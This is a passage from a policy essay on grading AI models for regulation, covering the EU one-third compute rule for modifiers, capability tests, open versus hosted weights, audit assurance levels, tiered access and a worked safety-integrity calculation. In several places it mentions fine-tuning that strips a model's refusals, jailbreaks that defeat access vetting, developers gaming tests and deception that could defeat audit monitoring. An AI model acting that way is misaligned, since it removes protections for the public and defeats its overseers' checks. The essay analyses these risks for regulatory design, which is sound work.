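| Other general-purpose model | A third of the original training compute | About 3.3 × 10^22, a third of 10^23 |

For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the limit is about 1.7 × 10^26. A company that fine-tunes it with 10^24 operations uses 0.2% of the original compute, which is far below the limit regardless of how the fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour. At the training costs in Epoch's database, 10^24 operations would cost a few million dollars, comparable to the budget of OpenAI's hypothetical attacker. Removing refusals would probably take much less compute.

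None of the techniques in the 2023 survey would have reached a third of the original training compute either. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text used the most, at about 10%. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently exceed the limit, and says the rule is mainly meant for a time when companies use more compute to modify models.

Under the fallback values, a company can become a provider just because it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. For the 5 × 10^26 model, its limit would be 3.3 × 10^24 operations, fifty times lower than if it knew the figure. If it fine-tuned the model with 10^25 operations, it would become a provider, while a company that knew the figure could do the same work without becoming one. This difference gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure, but it is unrelated to the hazard.

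Several modifications can also add up. Three companies could fine-tune a model one after another, each using 30% of the original compute, and none would exceed the one-third limit. A company could also add 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The total would pass the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, but the modification is only 22% of the original compute, so apparently neither the original developer nor the modifier would have to notify the Commission. Because the one-third figure is indicative, the Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider if the changes were significant enough.

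A modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties if the original model has no systemic risk. For instance, it documents only its own changes. But if the original has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties in Article 55.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that the one-third limit applies only to downstream companies. Anything the original developer does after the main training run counts as work on the same model, so its existing duties continue however small the change. If the developer removed the refusals itself, it would have to consider the effect on systemic risk, but another company that did the same with little compute would have no such duty as a model provider.

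Sometimes it is unclear who has modified the model. A hospital software company might fine-tune a model through the developer's online service without holding the weights. The guidelines call for assessing such cases individually and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. The developer could then be responsible for the modified model, which seems reasonable because the developer can inspect and withdraw it.

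### The case for a simple rule

Most companies that adapt models are not trying to make weapons, and a rule based on compute costs them almost nothing to apply. If the hospital software company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of medical notes, the usual formula gives:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

If the original training used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the modification is less than 0.001% of it, so the company can establish in a few minutes that it is not a model provider. Testing the model for changes in every dangerous ability could cost far more than the fine-tuning, and the company may have nobody qualified to do it.

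Many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models, according to a European Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission says it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden.

The limit is relative for a similar reason. Training on the same amount of text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed limit would be stricter for companies that started with a larger model.

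A stricter rule might also do little against the most dangerous modifications, because a criminal who strips the refusals from a downloaded model will not comply with it. From December 2027, the company that adapts a model for hospitals will have to analyse its triage product under the rules for high-risk systems, even if it is not the model's provider. Those rules cover many of the hazards that depend on how a model is used, which the one-third rule misses.

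The remaining gap is that honest companies may make a model more dangerous without realizing it. Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for ordinary scientific or cybersecurity work could also improve its harmful abilities. A company that sells a security-testing model could therefore create a serious hazard with very little compute. It would probably be willing to run some tests, but the one-third rule gives it no reason to.

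### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues explore an alternative in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which is to measure how the model's behaviour has changed or to predict the change from facts about the modification. They leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

The direct approach can use a *capability profile*, which gives the model's level in each of four broad cognitive areas. In an invented example, a modification might change a model's levels from 5.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.0 to 5.2, 4.0, 3.7 and 3.1. Adding up the differences, whether up or down, gives:

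total change = 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6

If a regulator had set the threshold at 0.5, this would count as a new model. The study argues for using the total rather than the largest single difference, partly because successive changes in the same direction add up. This would help when several companies modify a model in turn.

Testers can also compare the two models' answers to individual questions, with a correction for chance:

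similarity = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two unrelated models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of the questions, mostly because both are often right. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.7. Identical models would score 1 and unrelated ones 0.

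The two measures can give different results, since models with the same profile may make different mistakes. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because breadth defines a general-purpose model, and because the same tests could help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

That preference suits the legal question of whether a model is new better than the question of whether it has become more dangerous. A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests may keep almost the same capability profile, and if a model improves only at virology, its broad scores may hardly change. The study acknowledges that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leaves this problem to future work. Comparing individual answers could reveal that a model has stopped refusing if the questions included dangerous requests.

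The second approach uses *proxies* such as the cost of the modification, the compute, the amount and variety of data, or the number of weights changed. The one-third rule is one such proxy. But some fine-tuning methods achieve much more than others with the same compute, and removing a skill is generally easier than adding one. Compute is not a useful proxy for some changes, such as storing the weights less precisely to save memory.

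Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing each proxy before relying on it. Researchers would apply one type of modification to several models at different strengths, measure how much the models' capability profiles changed, and set a limit only if the proxy predicted those changes well. A regulator could start with the few methods that most companies use. If researchers found that a common method often removed refusals with 0.01% of the original compute, that would be strong evidence against relying on a threshold of one-third of the original compute for that method.

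### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that hosts its model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests over the internet. Davidson and colleagues point out that the developer can then monitor requests and answers, restrict features, limit how often people use the model, and stop risky enhancements. If testers discover a dangerous ability a year after release, the developer can add a filter that week or withdraw the model.

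Withdrawing a model can create new risks. A hospital that depends on a hosted model for triage needs notice and a fallback procedure, because losing the model on a crowded night would endanger patients. Withdrawal also can't undo past harm, recover stolen weights, or affect smaller models trained on the model's answers.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can keep a copy, remove the model's refusals and run it unobserved. The developer can publish a warning or stop offering the download, but it cannot recall the copies. Wallace and colleagues say that because OpenAI could not meaningfully intervene after release, it gave more weight to how much gpt-oss would add to existing dangers.

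Developers can't recall open weights after release, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence beforehand. A mistake in judging a hosted model may last only until somebody notices it, while a mistake in judging an open-weight model may last as long as anyone finds the model useful. The initial grade for an open-weight model therefore has to allow for modifications and techniques that appear years later.

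For use-dependent hazards, released weights can have an advantage over hosted models. A hospital that downloads a model can keep the exact version it tested and decide when to change it. A hosted model may behave differently after its developer updates it, even if the update was meant to make it safer. Customers who use hosted models for safety-related work would need fixed versions, advance notice of changes and time to repeat their tests.

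### Safety margins, retesting and reclassification

A *safety margin* means applying safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level. One way to create a margin is to lower the pass mark. According to Davidson and colleagues, under Anthropic's 2023 policy a task counted as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold counted as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks.

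Anthropic's margin of six times the effective compute, which it dropped in 2024, would have covered a technique in the survey worth a fivefold increase in compute but not one worth a twentyfold increase. This comparison is loose because a gain on a mathematics test is weak evidence of a gain in weapons-related capability. Combining techniques can produce still larger gains, though Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns. The EU Code of Practice now requires a safety margin but does not fix its size. Google DeepMind's alert levels serve a similar purpose.

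A margin matters most for released weights, because the developer cannot add safeguards to the copies later. For a hosted model, monitoring and the ability to intervene can replace part of the margin. A developer relying on them would need to show that it could detect a new danger and respond before much harm occurred.

Retesting is the other way to deal with gains after release. Under the guidelines, developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The European Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, but does not specify the length of the intervals. A test every six months would be easy for a regulator to check, but a powerful new technique could appear a week after the last test. A developer should therefore also retest when it adds a tool, opens a fine-tuning service,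 sees a sharp rise in use or learns of a serious incident.

The EU's rules for reclassifying a model mostly depend on compute and on decisions by the Commission:

- A developer must keep track of its training compute throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission if later training takes the total past 10^25.
- If the Commission has accepted that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.
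- A developer whose model the Commission has designated may ask it to reconsider after six months if there are new reasons.

A new prompting technique that doubled a model's success at cyberattacks would not change its training compute, so it would not trigger a notification under the first rule. If the model was already in the systemic-risk class, its developer should detect the change through continuous assessment. For a model below the threshold, the Commission would have to learn about the technique and then decide to designate the model. If the weights were already public, designation would give the developer new duties but would not change the copies on other people's computers.

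## How could the different ways of grading be combined?

The four ways of grading described so far apply to different things at different times, and each has a gap that another might fill.

| | Integrity levels | EU categories for AI systems | Compute thresholds | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the grade | A safety function, then the components that perform it | A system, mainly by its intended purpose | A model, by its training compute | A model, by what it can do in tests |
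| Derivation inputs | All five | Severity, exposure and control, considered once for a whole group of uses | None directly | Hazard, severity and control, with exposure and tolerable risk mostly in words |
| Who decides | Engineers, with assessors checking | Legislators write the list and providers apply it | Legislators set the figure and developers report theirs | The developer |
| When | During design | Before sale | Before or during training | Once there is a model to test |
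| Rigor that follows | More objectives or stricter methods at each level | One set of requirements for all high-risk systems | Tests, reports and security | Stronger safeguards, sometimes a pause |
| Main gap | Needs a defined use | Misses dangers outside the listed purposes | Misses capable models trained with little compute | Misses hazards that depend on use |

A second gap in capability thresholds is that the developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and can change either. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, claims that within two years all three top developers weakened their safety promises or found ways round them. This is a campaigner's view, but Anthropic's looser commitment to delay models fits it.

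The three AI schemes also barely cover how many people rely on a model or how much to trust its grade. Some of the proposals below address these questions.

### A compute filter followed by capability tests

Heim and Koessler propose using compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to choose the safeguards. Suppose developers release 100 models a year, five of them dangerous, and a thorough outside test costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $50 million. If only the 20 models above a compute threshold are tested, the cost falls to $10 million, and the tests can show which of those are harmless. But if one of the five dangerous models falls below the threshold, nobody will test it, so better tests wouldn't catch it.

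The filter worked well while developers improved their models mainly by making training runs larger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could then see which companies were scaling up by tracking scarce resources such as chips and energy, and roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

That link has weakened since reasoning models appeared. Training compute has also become harder to define, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a law would have to answer before anyone could apply the filter:

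- If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier saved copy, does the lost computation count?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training?
- If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, does a smaller model built on that design fall under the rules too?

Two American states could answer differently, and the same model would then have duties in one and not in the other.

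A regulator can miss fewer dangerous models by setting the filter well below the level that worries it. In the example, sending 40 models to the testers instead of 20 would cost another $10 million, which seems cheap if it catches the fifth dangerous model.

### Capability tests paired with safety benchmarks

A model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, therefore proposes two triggers. One is a high score on general tasks such as mathematics and programming. The other is a poor score on *safety benchmarks*, which measure how often a model does something harmful, such as answering a request for help with a weapon. To save money, the testing has two tiers:

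1. Every general-purpose model takes a cheap set of capability tests, plus quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in simulated chats. Models that score below a minimum and raise no red flags normally need no further tests.
2. The remaining models take targeted tests on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. So does any model meant for a high-risk field, such as medical diagnosis.

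The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a method for calculating the capability score. The method combines results from several benchmarks, using statistically set weights, and compares the total with a reference model that the authority chooses.

The way testers combine scores can decide the outcome. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) examines several kinds of average for the related question of which models count as general-purpose. A model that scores 5 in three areas and 1 in the fourth has an ordinary average of 4, but a harmonic mean, which penalizes weak areas, of only 2.5. If the pass mark were 3, the model would pass on the ordinary average and fail on the harmonic mean.

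Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of risk. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Vanschoren also warns that developers could game the tests, and suggests that experts review them every six months.

A bigger problem is the order of the tiers. A small model that is good at virology and poor at everything else could pass the first tier without anyone testing it on virology, even though safety benchmarks are supposed to catch this kind of model. Adding a few quick questions on virology and hacking to the first tier would help. The second tier has a different weakness. A model meant for hospitals would be tested there on weapons and manipulation, which would not show whether it ranks patients in the wrong order.

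Good safety scores may not last either. Further training can remove a model's refusals, as it did with gpt-oss, so a score that depends on refusals is weak evidence that a model with public weights is safe. For stronger evidence, testers would have to remove the refusals before running the safety benchmark, which would then mostly measure capability.

### Counting users

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues propose measuring a model's *reach*, defined as the number of people who interact directly with it, in the Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025). Each month, companies that offer the model through an app or a programming interface would report how many users sent it more than a set number of requests, and the authority would add up the reports. Adding them up matters for open models because many companies can host the same one. Five hosts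 with 300,000 users each would give a model a reach of 1.5 million, even though each host looks small on its own.

The scheme needs two user thresholds. Companies with fewer than a few thousand users would not have to report, but Röttger and colleagues expect that hundreds of companies still would. Reach would count towards systemic risk only above a much higher threshold, perhaps millions of users. Most companies probably track their user numbers already, but outsiders know so little about these numbers that the researchers suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds.

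They are concerned about bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political question does little to any one user, but it could shift opinion across a country. They think such harm is almost certainly happening now. They also accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, and that adding it could distract regulators from more severe dangers. That distraction would be a problem for the AI Office because its evaluation unit is small.

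Reach is also a poor substitute for exposure in a hazard analysis. If 500 nurses use a triage tool to rank 200,000 patients a year, its reach is 500 because the patients never interact with the model, but an engineer would count the patients as exposed. Röttger and colleagues deliberately leave out use in critical settings such as healthcare, so their measure works better for bias in popular chatbots than for safety functions.

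### Duties attached to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the companies that build the most advanced models than the models themselves. They estimate that five to ten American companies are developing such models. The rules might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computation. The duties could then cover everything a company does, including protecting research secrets and watching for employees who might sabotage its safety systems.

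Their main evidence is that American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because risky financial products change too fast for rules about each one. The Hugging Face incident, a year after their paper, also supports their argument. It mainly involved an unreleased model, which a grade assigned at release would not have covered.

A spending trigger would cover start-ups that have billions from investors but no sales, and so escape California's heaviest duties. It would also be harder to avoid than a compute threshold. A developer can get one model below a compute threshold by trimming its training text, but to stay below a spending limit it would have to restrain its research as a whole.

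Company-based rules can miss small companies that do serious harm. Röttger and colleagues reject company size as a test for reporting because a small provider can have many users, and distillation lets a small team build a capable model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to replace all others, but their approach would still need some other rule to cover such a team. A company's status also would not help a hospital choose between two of that company's models.

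### Grading the depth of an audit

A developer's claim that its model is below a threshold is only as reliable as the checking behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) that describe how thoroughly outsiders have checked such claims.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
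|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system through its interface, and a little internal information | Undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Key systems with safeguards removed, internal records, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
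| AAL-3 | Years | All models in full, and any process or decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they rerun some of its tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-4 draws on arms control and should convince even a party that expects the company to cheat.

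In a paper published six months before the Hugging Face incident, Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. Auditors might find that a developer's main chatbot is well protected and never learn that the developer also has a riskier research model.

There is little evidence so far that the levels work. Auditors had run only early pilots at AAL-1 when the paper appeared in January 2026. According to the paper, AAL-2 should become achievable by the middle of that year with some investment, and the two highest levels might follow in early and late 2027 if large investments began soon. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but audits at the lower levels look affordable. For a model that cost $50 million to train, an AAL-1 audit would add about 1% to that cost.

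An AAL measures the auditors' confidence in their conclusion, so a company with terrible safeguards could get a high one. Buyers could easily misread "AAL-3" as "very safe", just as they might mistake a controller's systematic capability for a SIL.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers, but leave the rest open. They set out the methods for each level without the hazard analysis that engineers would use to choose a level. Capability thresholds could supply part of that analysis. A regulator might accept AAL-1 for a model clearly below every threshold and require AAL-2 for one that has crossed any. For the most dangerous models it would probably want AAL-3, which nobody can yet provide.

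### Grading by form of access

Developers have begun to give different customers different versions of the same model. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain American organisations could get Mythos at launch.

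Anthropic graded the two versions' capability separately from their safeguards. It tested the underlying model for help with weapons, partly on an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. It treated the model as having reached CB-1, and that judgement applies to both versions.

Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities through a narrower product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any business on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it without getting direct access to the model. Engineers similarly limit a component by restricting what it connects to.

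OpenAI grades both the model and the customer. When it announced GPT-6 Astra's release, it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The group included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has since set out rules for its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, which has two tiers of approved users, Blue and Red.

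| Model | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

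The table works much like the military standard's software matrix, with the model's ability on one axis and a measure of control on the other. OpenAI also became more cautious. In September it planned to open Astra's advanced features to Blue users, but most of them still get the standard safeguards. Approved customers may not build the relaxed version into products for others, so OpenAI in effect enforces an assumption about how the model will be used.

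Vetting mainly reduces the number of people who could misuse an ability, and it lets defenders use abilities that would be too risky to offer everyone. However, it doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer. It also fails if somebody steals the weights or finds a reliable jailbreak, and it cannot work for weights that are already public. Vetting also burdens honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and a small hospital may find it harder to get approval than a large security company does.

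### One model through a combined scheme

Suppose a developer plans a general-purpose model that will need 4 × 10^25 operations to train, and a chemical company later wants to use it to control the heating of a pressure vessel. A combined scheme could have six steps.

| Step | What existing methods support | What depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute filter | Estimating and checking the compute | Where to put the filter |
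| 2. Capability tests | Showing that the model has an ability | Ruling an ability out |
| 3. Baseline for model-borne hazards | Security, filters, monitoring, tests of refusals | How much remaining risk to accept |
| 4. Assumptions of use | Writing and checking conditions, as car suppliers do | Which uses and conditions to foresee |
| 5. Integrity level for the shutdown | The IEC 61508 calculation | How often the model will cause danger |
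| 6. Retesting | Impact analysis, version control, automatic monitoring | Which changes are large enough to matter |

**Filter.** The planned compute is four times the EU threshold, so the model goes on to testing. Under DATUREX's *Recital 112*, a copy of the AI Act's explanatory text, developers notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so they need not wait until training is over. The regulator also tests a random sample of smaller models, which discourages developers from stopping just below the threshold.

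The developer tests the model's capabilities with its refusals removed and with the tools an attacker would have. The model finds serious flaws in well-defended software, so it has clearly crossed the first cybersecurity threshold. The biology results are ambiguous, and the developer treats that threshold as crossed too, as a precaution. Outside auditors working at AAL-2 rerun a sample of the tests. They can confirm the cybersecurity result, but if the tests had found no such ability, they could not have proved that the model lacked it.

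Some safeguards now form a baseline that applies however the model is used. The developer protects the weights, filters dangerous requests, monitors agents and offers the strongest cyber features only to vetted defenders. It also analyses the hazards of its own laboratory, where the model first has access to computers. Engineers can measure how often people get past the filters, but somebody must set a tolerable risk before they can say whether that rate is low enough.

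**Assumptions of use.** The developer gives the chemical company a short list of conditions:

- The model may not be the only protection against any dangerous event.
- Its developer tested it on text in English and French, not on raw sensor readings.
- It may use only the tools on an attached list.
- The customer must keep to a fixed version and repeat its own tests before changing it.

The second condition is a problem because the company wanted to feed the model sensor readings. It has to test this use itself or put the readings into a form that the developer's tests covered. The company also needs its own hazard analysis, because there may be a condition that nobody thought to write down.

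**Integrity level.** The company does not try to give the model a SIL. It treats the model as a possible cause of dangerous rises in pressure and grades the conventional shutdown that has to stop them. The plant already has 0.5 such rises a year, the alarm layer fails one time in ten, and the company still tolerates one rupture in 100,000 years. The engineers assume that the model will cause two more rises a year:

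permitted probability of failure on demand = 0.00001 ÷ (2.5 × 0.1) = 0.00004

The shutdown may then fail on only one demand in 25,000, which requires SIL 4. To avoid this, the engineers fit a mechanical stop that limits the heating whatever the model commands. They expect it to block nine in ten of the dangerous commands, so the model causes only 0.2 rises a year:

0.00001 ÷ (0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.00014

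The shutdown is now allowed to fail on at most one demand in 7,000, so SIL 3 is enough. This assumes that the alarm does not depend on the model. If the model also decided which alarms the operators saw, the engineers could not count the alarm as a layer of protection, and the shutdown would need SIL 4 even with the stop.

The arithmetic is standard, but the figure of two rises a year is a guess. If the true figure were 20, the plant would again need SIL 4, even with the stop. The company could depend less on the guess by fitting a stop that it can show works almost every time.

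Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings should lapse when those conditions change. Here the developer would retest after adding a tool, after a serious incident, or after somebody published a technique that made similar models much more capable. If the developer adds a web browser six months later, it repeats the cybersecurity tests, but the plant can keep its fixed version and its SIL 3 calculation.

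The plant needs its own triggers. The mechanical stop can record every command it blocks, and the engineers expected it to block about two a year. If it blocks ten in the first month, their estimate was far too low, and they should take the model off the heating controls until they have repeated the analysis.
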